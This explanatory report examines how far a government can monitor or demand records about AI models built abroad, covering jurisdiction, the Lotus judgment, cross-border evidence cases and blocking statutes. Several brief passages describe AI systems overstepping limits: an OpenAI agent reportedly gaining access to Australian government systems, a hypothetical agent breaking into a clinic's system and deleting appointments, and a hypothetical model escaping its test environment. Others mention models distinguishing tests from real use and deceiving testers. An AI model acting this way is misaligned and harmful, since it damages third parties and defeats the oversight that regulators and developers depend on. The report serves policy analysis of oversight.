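# How far a national government can monitor AI that is built abroad

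## What national AI monitoring is and what jurisdiction means

A company can train an AI model in one country and run it on servers in a second, and the model can do damage in a third. Officials in the third country will want to know what happened and whether it could happen again. Much of the evidence is with the company or on the servers, and those officials cannot compel anyone in the other two countries to hand it over.

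National AI monitoring is a government's ongoing collection of information about AI capabilities, use, incidents and harms. It differs from an investigation, which starts with one event and ends with a finding, though both often use the same records. Governments worry most about frontier models, which are general-purpose models (able to do many kinds of work, from drafting text to operating a computer) at or near the highest capability of their time.

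Few countries build frontier AI models. The United States produced 64.5% of the 2024 models that the research organisation Epoch AI classed as notable, and China produced 24.2%, according to figures cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of scientific evidence with more than 100 expert contributors. These figures include models that are not at the frontier, because a model can count as notable for its citations or number of users. Production of frontier models is probably more concentrated. For nearly every government outside the United States and China, monitoring frontier AI mostly means monitoring foreign companies.

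### What a government collects

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021) made an early case for permanent government monitoring of AI. It proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI systems, contracting out parts of the work, and warned that private interests would otherwise exploit the lack of measurement to deploy harmful technology. The proposed tasks included continuously analyzing deployed systems for harm and assessing how mature particular capabilities were in fields that mattered to policy. Officials can do much of this without anyone's permission, for example by counting published research papers by country, as the proposal suggested, or by trying out a system that is on sale.

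*The Closing Window* (2026) asks for much more. At a minimum, it calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, and protection for whistleblowers, because a company could otherwise train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew it existed. These duties would apply to domestic developers. The paper also urges governments to track AI progress in other countries, partly to judge the global level of risk. A government cannot simply impose the same duties there, however, because a foreign developer may be outside its jurisdiction.

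Developers' own reports are the most common input to monitoring. Companies usually publish a "model card" or "system card" with a new model. The card gives the results of pre-release tests, some facts about training and the known limitations. Twelve companies also published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. Developers decide what goes into these documents. Bengio and colleagues note that companies usually disclose little about their training data, sometimes for good reasons such as security and sometimes in a way that conceals bad practice.

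A government can test a model itself and compare the results with the company's account. An AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, can give a model fixed tasks or have specialists try to break its safeguards. However, test results do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and models have become better at telling a test from real work, so a test that finds no problems is weaker evidence than it seems.

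Incident reports describe cases in which the development or use of AI caused harm. Some schemes also cover near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Unlike test results, these reports can come from victims and businesses that use a model as well as from its developer, so they are the easiest input for a country without its own developers to gather.

Compute records cover who owns advanced chips, where the chips are and how much computation went into training a model. Chip sellers and data-centre operators hold part of this information. It indicates the scale of a project but is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, especially now that developers also improve performance by using more computation each time a model answers.

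In an inspection, officials enter a company's premises, examine its files and systems, and question its staff. A private auditor can do similar work if the company agrees. An inspector has legal authority to inspect and can compare what the company told the government with the company's own records.

Even with all of this, a government would have trouble judging how dangerous the AI is. A high score on a benchmark, a standard test of performance, does not translate directly into a level of risk. *The Closing Window* concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities and that research on how AI could cause catastrophes is at an early stage.

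### Voluntary and compulsory collection

A government can ask developers for information, which they may decline to give, or require it by law, with consequences for refusal. On the voluntary side, 16 developers from several countries promised at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and 17 Chinese companies made their own pledges that December. At least 20 developers have also published reports under the Hiroshima Process, a scheme of the G7 group of large economies. The European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, and California's Senate Bill 53 both require developers by law to share certain information about risk.

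Voluntary commitments and legal duties can overlap. Companies choose whether to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, and more than two dozen had signed by December 2025, but the code is a way to comply with duties that the AI Act imposes on them whether or not they sign.

The evidence does not yet show how much better compulsion works than voluntary commitments. Bengio and colleagues cite one study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, and they note that outsiders have seldom checked whether developers follow their own safety frameworks. They also say it is uncertain how useful the new legal schemes will be in practice, because the schemes are so recent. A foreign developer can choose to answer any government's requests and stop whenever it likes, but a government can compel answers only where it has the authority to demand them and the means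 to enforce the demand, which is a question of jurisdiction.

### Three kinds of jurisdiction

Jurisdiction is a state's legal authority over people, property and events. International lawyers divide it into three parts, which Kamminga (2020), in *Extraterritoriality*, defines by what the state does:

- Prescriptive jurisdiction is the authority to make rules that apply to given persons or conduct, sometimes abroad.
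- Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of a state's courts to decide a dispute.
- Enforcement jurisdiction is the authority to compel compliance by inspection, seizure, arrest or penalty, and it normally ends at the state's own territory.

Ryngaert (2014) points out in *Jurisdiction* that the powers to make, apply and enforce rules tend to follow one another, since a state that makes a rule will usually want to apply and enforce it. In exceptional cases, a state settles for a symbolic rule.

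A country can have the authority to make a rule and judge violations of it without being able to enforce it abroad. Suppose a country bans sales calls to homes after nine in the evening, wherever the caller is, and a call centre abroad keeps calling its residents at midnight. The legislature had good grounds for the rule because the calls disturb people inside the country. A court there may well hear a complaint and impose a fine. But if the call centre has no office, staff or money in the country, the fine will go unpaid. The country's inspectors are also not allowed to enter the call centre and copy its call log, so they have to ask the authorities of the country where it is located. If the company opens a local branch, the country can enforce the rule through that branch.

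A state needs some connection with conduct abroad to make a rule for it. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, lists the usual connections. A state may make law for conduct that takes place wholly or largely in its territory, for its nationals at home and abroad, for certain foreign conduct against its security, and for conduct elsewhere that has, or is intended to have, a substantial effect in its territory. Lawyers call the last of these the effects principle. The EU has relied on it in competition cases against Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. However, Kamminga notes that states do not agree on its precise contents and tend to pick whichever principle of jurisdiction suits their policy.

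An AI model that damages computers or injures people in a country clearly has an effect there. Monitoring is harder to justify by such effects, because a government wants to know about a model before it causes damage. A foreign developer that has sold nothing and harmed nobody in the country may have no connection with it. The government could argue that the model threatens its security, but Kamminga considers the conditions for that argument poorly defined.

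Lawyers also disagree about whether international law limits when courts may judge events abroad. Kamminga holds that it requires a sufficient connection. Opinio Juris' *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) argues that states restrain their courts out of comity, the courtesy that states show one another, and not out of a sense of legal duty. This disagreement matters little for monitoring, because a judgment against an absent company produces no documents until somebody enforces it, and lawyers hardly disagree about enforcement. Officials who act in another country without its consent break international law, a rule that lawyers usually trace to an international judgment of 1927.

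### Four questions for any case

A model's home state is the country where its developer is established and does its main development work. An affected state is any other country where people use the model or where it causes harm. Australia was an affected state when an agent belonging to OpenAI, an American company, gained access to Australian government systems. A country can be the home state for one model and an affected state for another.

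Those labels leave out the places that hold servers and the places where the developer does business. Four questions cover them all:

1. Where is the developer established?
2. Where are the computers and records?
3. Where is the model offered?
4. Where does the harm fall?

A hypothetical developer, Larkfield, has its headquarters and research staff in Country A. It rents a data centre in Country B to run its AI model and store logs of the model's activity. It sells access to the model to businesses in Country C. One customer there, a billing firm, uses the model to set up an agent (a system that acts on a computer with little supervision) to chase unpaid invoices. The agent breaks into the booking system of a clinic in Country D and deletes three weeks of appointments. Larkfield has never offered the model in Country D.

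| Question | Answer | What the authorities there can do, if their own law gives them the power |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the developer established? | Country A | Inspect Larkfield's offices, question its staff, penalise a refusal |
| Where are the computers and records? | Country B | Order the data centre to preserve and produce the logs |
| Where is the model offered? | Country C | Question the billing firm; set conditions for the sale of the model |
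| Where does the harm fall? | Country D | Examine the clinic's system, apply the law on computer crime, ask the other three for help |

The condition in the last column matters because international law may permit a country to inspect a company in its territory, but no inspection will happen unless a statute gives some agency the power to carry it out.

Country D has the strongest reason to investigate but the least evidence. The clinic's records could show when the agent entered and what it deleted, but not what instructions the billing firm gave, whether Larkfield had seen the same behaviour in testing, or whether the agent had done it elsewhere. Officials in Country A could find out much of this, but they have no victim in their own country and may never have heard of the clinic.

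Small changes to the facts would change what each country could do. If Larkfield had an office in Country D, the authorities there could search it and collect a fine. If the agent had broken out while Larkfield was still testing it, the model would not be available anywhere and Country C would no longer be involved. Such internal use, meaning a developer's use of a model inside the company, matters because leading companies have more capable systems in-house than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues report. If Larkfield had published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could run a copy on their own machines. The relevant computers might then be anywhere, and there would be no central log to request.

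### Harms across borders and the price of coordination

Bengio and colleagues count cross-border governance among ten challenges that general-purpose AI poses for policymakers. Developers often deploy their systems in other jurisdictions, and harm may occur far from the country where the model was built or trained. A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in health care, finance and education, so a single fault can cause trouble in many places at once. A government that collects only domestic reports would miss incidents elsewhere and could easily mistake a widespread fault for a local one.

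Without strong coordination, they argue, countries find it harder to deal with damage that crosses borders and with firms that relocate to avoid stricter rules. Some governments also have far less capacity to govern AI than others. Incompatible national standards can split markets or make safety measures less effective.

Bengio and colleagues give the costs of coordination as much space as the benefits. They write that coordination constrains national sovereignty and reduces experimentation with different rules. Negotiations among countries with different priorities can drag on, and the outcome may leave a country less free to fit its rules to its own economy, culture and institutions. They therefore leave open whether, where and how countries need to coordinate. Their report makes no policy recommendations, and its passage on borders does not estimate how large these effects are.

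Most of the drawbacks listed come from adopting common rules. An agreement to exchange evidence should have fewer of them, because Country A could tell Country D what it knows about Larkfield while each country kept its own standards for AI. The two would still have to negotiate which agency may disclose what, and how the recipient may use it.

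## Why the power to demand information stops at the border

Country D could pass a law requiring any AI developer whose agent damages a computer in the country to hand over its logs. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer in Country A, would then be legally required to comply, but Country D could not enforce that requirement in Country A. This limit comes from a 1927 international judgment about a collision at sea.

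### The *Lotus* judgment

On 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish coal ship, the *Boz-Kourt*, on the high seas. The Turkish ship sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked the officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him. A Turkish court sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a small fine. France protested that only French courts could try an officer for what he did on a French ship. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice, and it ruled in 1927.

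France argued that Turkey needed a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, and Turkey replied that it could prosecute unless a rule forbade it. The Court held that a state may not exercise its power in any form in another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it. Within its own territory, however, a state has wide discretion to apply its laws and courts to events abroad unless a rule forbids it. The Court found no such rule, so Turkey had acted lawfully.

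The judgment gives the example of a warship that is nearby when a ship of its own country collides with a foreign one. If the warship sent an officer aboard the foreign ship to investigate or take evidence, the Court wrote, that would undoubtedly break international law. Turkish police could question Demons because he had arrived in a Turkish port, but they could not have boarded the *Lotus* at sea to question him, even though the collision, the victims and the Turkish criminal code would have been the same.

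Serdy (2026) reports near-universal disapproval of the judgment today. Later treaties reversed its result for collisions at sea, so that normally only the ship's flag state or the accused person's own state may prosecute. Critics mostly object to the idea that a state may make law for the whole world unless a rule forbids it, and many lawyers would require a connection to the state, such as nationality or a substantial effect. The judgment's ban on exercising power in foreign territory, which is the part that limits monitoring, has lasted much better.

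### Effects at home as a ground for making law

The Court treated the *Boz-Kourt* as Turkish territory. It observed that courts in many countries regard an offence as committed at home if its effects occur there, even when the offender was abroad. This was an early statement of the effects principle.

Competition law shows how far the reasoning can go. In the *Wood Pulp* case, which the Court of Appeal of England and Wales recounts in *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (2024), the European Court of Justice considered a price cartel among wood-pulp suppliers. Most of them were outside the Common Market, in Canada, the United States, Sweden and Finland. The judges held that European competition law applied because the suppliers had put their agreement into practice in the Common Market, whether or not they had branches or subsidiaries there. If the place of the agreement decided the matter, companies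 could escape the law by meeting elsewhere. (The judges based this on conduct inside the market, which is a narrower ground than effects alone.)

The wording of British competition law goes a little further. According to the Court of Appeal, it covers a cartel among companies in the United States, Canada and Japan with no physical presence in Britain if they intend to carry out their agreement in Britain, even if they have not yet done so. An AI regulator would want a similar rule for models that have not yet done any damage.

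*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports on a meeting of experts about a bill that the British government was then preparing. It proposes a clause to cover any company whose AI could foreseeably do substantial harm in Britain. The clause would be a backstop, because Britain would ordinarily rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. The paper also warns the government against going too far in asserting its power abroad.

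Such a clause could cover a model that nobody had yet released in Britain, but the regulator might struggle to use it. To show that harm was foreseeable, the regulator would need to know what the model could do, and the developer would hold most of that evidence. The clause would not help officials collect it. A wider law requires more companies to answer, but the regulator can still act only against people and property within its own borders.

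### An information order from statute to collection

An information order depends on a statute that lets an agency demand documents. British courts presume that Parliament does not intend its statutes to apply abroad, so an agency that relies on general wording may have no power over a foreign company. In *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the UK Supreme Court ruled that the power of the Serious Fraud Office, which investigates complex fraud, did not cover a foreign company.

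In April 2017, the Office sent an order to the British subsidiary of KBR, Inc, an American company. The subsidiary handed over some material and said that its parent in the United States held the rest, if it existed. The Office then arranged a meeting in London and insisted that officers of the parent attend. When the visitors said that their board needed time to consider the request, officials added the name of KBR's general counsel to a second order, which they had prepared beforehand, and gave it to her. The statute allowed the Office to require documents from "any other person", and the High Court thought that this included a foreign company with a sufficient connection to Britain.

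The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. KBR, Inc had never done business in Britain, and its officers' attendance at one meeting did not change that. When Parliament wants a law to apply abroad, it often says so expressly, and here it had not. The judges also considered comity and the procedures Parliament had set up for asking other countries for evidence. According to the court's summary, reading a "sufficient connection" test into the statute would have meant rewriting it.

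The Competition and Markets Authority, the British competition regulator, had more success when it demanded documents from BMW and Volkswagen in Germany in 2022 about a suspected cartel in the recycling of old vehicles. A lower court set the orders aside, but the Court of Appeal held that the regulator's power did apply abroad, because Parliament had deliberately banned foreign cartels aimed at the British market and the power existed to investigate them. *UK watchdog's information request to BMW in Germany was lawful* (Menon, 2024) reports that the judges feared a narrower power would encourage conspirators to move offshore. The law firm Ashurst notes that the lower court's ruling had already led the government to propose an amendment to settle the matter expressly.

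A legislature that wants logs from foreign AI developers would be wise to say so in the statute. It would also have to decide what justifies an order to hand them over. The competition regulator needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach before it can investigate, but an agency that monitors AI continuously will often have no such grounds.

Next, the agency has to serve the order, which means delivering it in a legally recognised way. A local branch has an address and someone to accept the papers, but with a wholly foreign company the agency has to find out who runs it and how to reach them. Some countries also treat delivering a compulsory foreign order on their soil as an official act that needs their consent. In the KBR case, the company argued that handing papers to a visiting executive was not valid service. The High Court rejected the argument, but an agency can hardly rely on executives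 visiting the country.

A company that receives an order may object that the agency lacks the power to make it, that another company has the documents, or that foreign law forbids disclosure. In the BMW case, the British subsidiary said it could not call for documents held by its German parent. The parent declined to answer because it had been advised that the regulator had no power over it, and added that answering voluntarily might breach German and EU data protection law. The judgment on appeal came more than 21 months after the order to BMW. KBR's challenge took about three and a half years from the order to the final ruling. An AI developer could train and replace several models in that time.

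If the company refuses, the agency may ask a court for an order or a search warrant. The court can punish people within its reach who disobey an order, and a warrant lets officials search premises in the country. When the UK competition regulator investigated Volkswagen, it searched the company's British subsidiary but did not try to search premises outside the United Kingdom. If a company has no local office, officials have no premises to search and the court has nobody to summon.

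A regulator can fine a foreign company more easily than it can make the company hand over information. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, enforces a 2023 law on online safety and has tried to apply it to the American message board 4chan. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into 4chan and its compliance with duties to protect its users* (2025), the regulator formally demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk of illegal content on 14 April 2025. When 4chan did not reply, Ofcom opened an investigation in June, issued a provisional finding and, in October, fined it £20,000 for failing to answer that request and another about its revenue. Ofcom added £100 for each further day without a response, up to 60 days. A later letter from Ofcom records that the daily penalty ran for the full period, adding £6,000. Eight months after the first demand, Ofcom still did not have a complete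 answer.

In March 2026 Ofcom fined 4chan another £520,000 for breaching other duties. 4chan had not paid its earlier fines and indicated that it would not comply, according to City AM's *4Chan ridicules Ofcom after UK regulator issues £500K fine*. Its lawyer, Preston Byrne, claimed that Ofcom had not properly served its letters and said he would shred them, according to Biometric Update's *4chan won't play by UK age check rules*.

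A regulator's ability to collect a fine depends on where the company has assets. Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn't pay a fine* (2026) explains that if a company has assets in Britain, the regulator can obtain a judgment and have bailiffs seize and sell them. If the company has no assets in Britain, Ofcom may need help from foreign agencies or private specialists to identify assets and people. A foreign court must then agree to recognise the British judgment, and courts in many countries refuse to collect another state's fines.

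Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes an American court in 4chan's case against Ofcom as saying that Ofcom would probably have to enforce any judgment in the United States, where 4chan could seek the protection of American courts, since 4chan claims to have no presence abroad. Byrne is not a neutral source, and he acknowledges that these remarks were not part of the court's binding reasoning. But he also quotes Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, who told a parliamentary committee in October 2026 that if foreign courts get in the way, at some point "we have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money".

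Companies had paid two of the eleven fines Ofcom had imposed under the law by then, according to a news site's account of the same testimony quoted in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026). Three of the offending sites were operating as before, but four had blocked British users, so the law had some effect on companies that did not pay. A site's withdrawal from the country does little for a regulator that wants information, however, because the site's records leave too.

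Ofcom currently cannot ask a court to block a site solely because it has not paid a fine. *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom to a House of Lords committee, suggests changing this. A regulator that can restrict sales, as the EU can under its AI Act, has leverage even where it cannot collect fines. Collecting a fine would not by itself produce any documents, so a rich developer might pay a modest fine to keep its logs private.

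### When the records are abroad but the company is not

Storing records in another country does not usually protect a company from the authorities at home, because the order acts on the company there and no official has to go abroad. Both sides in the KBR case accepted that a British company would have to produce documents it held overseas. The UK Supreme Court doubted that this applied the law abroad in any material sense, since the company would simply bring the documents into the country.

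Corporate groups are more difficult. The lower court in the BMW case said a British company would have to produce documents in its control, including those held abroad and those of subsidiaries it controlled. This does not help a regulator much when the local company is the subsidiary, because a subsidiary cannot normally order its parent to hand over documents. The Court of Appeal later overturned the lower court's decision on the power to address the parent directly, but the local company still has the same practical difficulty.

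In 2013, American investigators in a drug case obtained a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft, an American company, could retrieve the emails from the United States but refused. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, recounts in *Microsoft v. U.S.* that Microsoft stressed Congress's use of the word "warrant", and that a warrant traditionally lets officers seize things only in American territory. The government replied that this kind of warrant worked like a subpoena, which orders a person to deliver records they control, wherever those records are. The court sided with Microsoft in 2016.

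The Supreme Court agreed to hear the case, but Congress changed the law in March 2018 by passing the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act). The Court declared the dispute moot on 17 April, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*.

The new provision, which appears in the United States Code as *Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2021), requires a provider to preserve or disclose communications and customer records within its "possession, custody, or control", whether they are inside or outside the United States. *Defining the Scope of 'Possession, Custody, or Control' for Privacy Issues* (2019) points out that Congress did not define those words. In other cases, some American courts have asked whether a company has a legal right to obtain the records, and others whether it can obtain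 them in practice. A subsidiary that has a password to its parent's system but no right to use it for this purpose might meet the practical test but not the legal one.

Companies can also arrange their storage with this rule in mind. *Legal Access to the Global Cloud* argues that people outside the United States can keep data beyond the exclusive reach of American law in several ways, including by changing how their cloud service is managed. For example, a customer could have a local company hold the data under terms that deny the American provider access.

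The CLOUD Act would be a poor tool for monitoring AI. It covers providers of communication and remote computing services and what they hold about their customers. A developer's training logs are its own records, not a customer's, although the developer may itself be a customer of a cloud company. If Larkfield stored its logs with an American cloud company in Country B, American investigators could order that company to produce them, but only with a suitable warrant in a criminal case.

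Country D could copy the statute word for word and gain much less from it than the United States does. The American version is powerful because so many large providers are American or do business in the United States. The US Department of Justice notes that providers with offices and storage in several countries may be subject to more than one country's laws. A country without such companies in its territory would have few providers to send orders to.

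States disagree about when logging in to a foreign server from home counts as exercising power abroad. The Budapest Convention, the main treaty on computer crime, allows officials to access publicly available data in another member country, and other data there if someone entitled to disclose it consents. It gives no general permission to enter a foreign company's systems.

### Asking the other state for evidence

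Mutual legal assistance is a procedure by which one state asks another to obtain evidence for it under the second state's law. An investigator usually sends a request to a central authority at home, which forwards it to its counterpart abroad. Officials there check the request and, if necessary, seek a court order against the company. The company then hands over the records, which return by the same route. This avoids the problem in the *Lotus* judgment because the second state exercises its own power in its own territory.

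The conditions placed on evidence obtained from another state are partly meant to reassure that state. According to the UK Supreme Court, a 1990 British law allowed investigators to use foreign evidence only for the purpose stated in the request and required them to return documents they no longer needed. The judges thought Parliament was unlikely to have created these safeguards while leaving the Serious Fraud Office free to avoid them by writing directly to foreign companies.

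Requesting evidence from another country is slow. In 1986, an official British inquiry called the older diplomatic channels slow and cumbersome. In 2013, a review group appointed by President Obama reported that requests to the United States took about ten months on average. The Council of Europe's cybercrime committee found in 2014 that six to 24 months was normal for requests under the Budapest Convention. Although both figures are more than a decade old and cover electronic evidence in general, a government should not count on seeing an AI company's logs in time to stop an incident.

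For monitoring, the restriction to criminal matters is an even bigger obstacle. Under the 1990 law, a British judge could issue a request only if there were reasonable grounds to suspect an offence and a prosecution or investigation was under way. Later legislation extended assistance to earlier stages of inquiry, but it still concerns crime. A regulator that wants to know how often a model tried to evade its controls during training has no offence to cite, and a regulator looking into a near miss with no victim may not have one either.

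Even a break-in by an AI agent may not meet the conditions for requesting another country's assistance. The Budapest Convention asks countries to punish people who intentionally access a computer without permission. When an agent does this against its developer's wishes, investigators may find no person with the necessary intent. Some states also refuse assistance if the conduct would not be a crime under their own law. Country D could therefore have a damaged clinic and a good reason to see Larkfield's logs, but no grounds for a request.

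Governments have built faster routes, mostly for criminal cases too:

- The CLOUD Act allows the United States to make agreements under which a partner country's investigators send orders directly to American providers. The agreement with the United Kingdom took effect in 2022 and the one with Australia in 2024. They cover serious crime.
- The EU's e-Evidence Regulation set 18 August 2026 as the date from which it applies. Authorities in one member state can order a service provider's establishment or legal representative in another to produce data, normally within ten days and in an emergency within eight hours. The orders must serve criminal proceedings or the enforcement of certain criminal sentences.
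- The Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention, which opened for signature in May 2022, provides for direct requests to foreign providers for information about subscribers, and for quicker help in emergencies. It needs five ratifications to enter into force. Serbia and Japan had ratified it by the end of 2023. It too is limited to criminal investigations and proceedings.

These schemes mainly concern emails, account details and stored customer data. They would be more useful to police tracing the person who instructed an agent than to a safety agency studying the developer's test results. Regulators can make their own agreements to exchange non-criminal information, if their laws permit it.

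### When home law forbids an answer

Even a developer willing to help may have a legal reason to refuse. Some countries have blocking statutes, which forbid people there to give certain information to foreign authorities. France passed one in 1968 and widened it in 1980. It forbids people to request or disclose economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information as evidence for foreign judicial or administrative proceedings, unless a treaty or another law allows it. It also forbids giving foreign authorities information whose disclosure would threaten French sovereignty, security or essential economic interests. Offenders face up to six months in prison or a fine. Since 2022, companies have also had to report foreign requests covered by the law to a government office.

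A French developer that received a foreign order for training logs would have to consider both provisions. Logs are technical information, so the 1980 rule would clearly cover disclosing them for a foreign penalty case. It might not cover a general questionnaire that wasn't intended for any proceedings, although the government could still object on security grounds. The exception for treaties encourages foreign authorities to use official channels.

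Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, bars organisations and individuals in China from giving any data stored there, sensitive or not, to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the approval of the Chinese authorities. In a serious case, a company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to five million yuan and may lose its licence. The law does not specify whether a foreign AI safety agency counts as a law enforcement body. A cautious company would seek approval before answering an agency that can impose penalties, and the Chinese government would then decide whether the company could share the data.

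American courts have long dealt with companies that must produce documents under one country's law and withhold them under another's. In the *Aérospatiale* case of 1987, two French aircraft manufacturers argued that a French statute prevented them from producing documents in an American lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held that American courts could still order production but should consider the foreign state's interests. Relevant factors include how important and specific the requested documents are, whether they originated in the United States, whether the party could get them another way, and which country's interests would suffer more. American courts have often ordered production, partly because French prosecutions are rare. British judges also take such conflicts into account. In the KBR case, the UK Supreme Court observed that a law requiring someone to do something in a foreign state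 that is illegal there may well violate international law.

This weighing matters in practice only if the court can enforce a penalty against the company. BMW has a large business in Britain, so it would have reason to fear a British penalty as well as a German one. A developer with no British business faces a real penalty only at home, so it risks little by obeying its home law.

American politicians have proposed another kind of protection in the GRANITE Act, a bill that was before both houses of Congress in October 2026. According to Byrne, who has promoted the bill and is quoted by Tsai, it would remove the immunity of foreign agencies that censor Americans and let the targets of their orders sue them in American courts. The bill responds to online speech laws, and its final wording would determine whether a demand for AI safety records could count as censorship. Most leading developers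 are based in the United States, so even a narrow law of this kind might make some foreign regulators hesitate.

### One demand for training logs, three versions of the company

Suppose Larkfield's model got out of its test environment during training and probed several outside servers before staff stopped it, but did no damage. The AI regulator in Country D hears about the incident and orders Larkfield to produce its logs within 28 days. Country D's statute expressly covers foreign developers, so the order gets past the first step, where the demand in the KBR case failed.

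In the first version, Larkfield has no office, staff or money in Country D, and it keeps the logs in Country A. The regulator emails the order and Larkfield does not reply. The regulator imposes a fine, which a court in Country D confirms. It then has to persuade a court in Country A to collect the money, and even if it succeeds, it still won't have the logs. Mutual legal assistance is probably unavailable because nobody appears to have committed a crime. The regulator's best hope is a counterpart in Country A that can demand the logs under its own law and is allowed to share them. Otherwise it has to rely on Larkfield's goodwill.

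In the second version, Larkfield has a sales subsidiary in Country D with eleven employees and a bank account. The regulator can serve papers there, search the office and question the staff. It may find contracts, customer complaints and whatever headquarters told the sales team about the incident. It will probably not find the training logs, since salespeople have no need for them and the subsidiary has no right to demand them from its parent.

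The regulator can still put pressure on the parent company. But the parent and the subsidiary are separate companies, so the statute determines whether the regulator can collect the parent's fine from the subsidiary's bank account. British competition law can treat a group as a single undertaking with shared liability, and an AI statute might need a similar rule. Without one, the regulator could perhaps seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary or money the subsidiary owes the parent. Larkfield will compare the likely penalties with the value of its business in Country D, and may close the office if sales there are small.

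In the third version, Larkfield has no subsidiary in Country D but rents space in a data centre there and keeps the logs on servers in it. The regulator can order the data centre's operator to preserve the logs, and can then enter the building and copy them, with a warrant if the law requires one. It doesn't need Country A's permission because it is acting in its own territory. A blocking statute in Country A might forbid Larkfield's employees to help, but it could not stop officials in Country D from copying the logs.

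The copies may still be hard to use. If Larkfield encrypted the logs and keeps the keys in Country A, the regulator has files it cannot read. The operator may be unable to help, and ordering Larkfield to hand over the keys would meet the same difficulties as the original demand. Even readable logs might refer to test names and internal tools that only Larkfield's engineers understand. The regulator also has to know the logs are in the building and act before someone deletes or moves them. After one such search, Larkfield would probably keep its next set of logs in Country A.

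## What a country cannot see when frontier models are built elsewhere

When Larkfield's model broke out of its test environment, the regulator in Country D at least knew that something had happened and which company to ask. Officials often know neither. A developer can train and use a model for months before anyone outside the company hears of it, and most of the records from those months are never shared.

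### Where the models and the computers are

The United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, China 35 and South Korea eight, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*. Britain, France, Canada, Singapore and Hong Kong had one each. Some models count for more than one country, but American or Chinese institutions helped produce roughly nine out of ten. Lower figures of 50 for the United States and 30 for China also circulate, from the first edition of the chapter *Research and Development* (2026), which used the data as they stood in February rather than April.

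These counts come from Epoch AI's hand-picked list, which includes models below the frontier and leaves out any that a company keeps secret.

Counting notable models by developer gives a closer view of the frontier. In 2025, OpenAI had 20, Google 14, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven and xAI five. Four of these companies are American and one is Chinese, and together they account for more than half of the year's models. But a company's researchers may work outside its home country. Stanford HAI counts Google DeepMind under Google, although its headquarters are in London. British officials therefore have a leading laboratory within reach, even though Britain has only one model in the national count.

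Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's GPU clusters (large groups of the chips that train and run AI) in May 2025, and China had 15%, according to Epoch AI. This estimate is more than a year old, and its data cover only 10–20% of global cluster performance, according to *US vs China*, an unsigned web page that uses the same data. China's share appears smaller when measured by ownership. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold in recent years.

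Neither figure shows who is using the chips. OpenAI gets most of its computing power from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories do not use much of the world's AI computing power at all. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese developers have rented restricted American chips in data centres outside China, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed with a new rule on 16 November 2026. A country with no frontier developer might therefore host a foreign company's training run without knowing it.

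### What evidence exists at each stage

The table covers a closed model from training to an incident. Customers can use a closed model only through the developer's service. The last column applies when neither the developer nor its home state cooperates with the government.

| Stage | Main evidence | Who holds it | What an outside government can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Training logs, data sources, early versions of the model | Developer, sometimes its cloud company | New data centres, chip sales, estimates of computing power |
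| Internal testing and use | Test results, logs of agents' activity, staff reports | Developer, any outside testers it invites | Almost nothing, unless an agent reaches an outside system |
| Release | Model card, the model's responses | Developer, the public | Published documents, results of its own tests |
| Customer use | Prompts and responses, account details | Developer, its customers | Records of customers in its territory, complaints |
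| Incident | Logs of the damaged system, logs of the model | Victim, developer | Traces on systems in its territory |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing the size, amount of training data and training time of several of their most resource-intensive models, according to Stanford HAI. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used to train a model from the type and number of chips, or from the model's design and training data. If they have neither, they can compare its benchmark scores with those of models whose computing power they know, but they need the finished model for that. Outsiders also cannot tell from these estimates whether the model tried to deceive its testers or leave its test environment.

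Release is the easiest stage to observe because the developer wants people to use the model. Even then, access can be uncertain. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two models for 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

After release, a government can question businesses that use the model in its territory. A bank or hospital should know which tasks it gave the model and what went wrong, but it will not know whether a customer in another country had the same fault. The developer can compare the two cases if it kept the logs.

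### Why internal use is hardest to observe

A model in training or internal use has no foreign customers who could complain and no foreign sales that a government could restrict. The developer also has a commercial reason to keep it secret, since describing an unreleased model would help its competitors.

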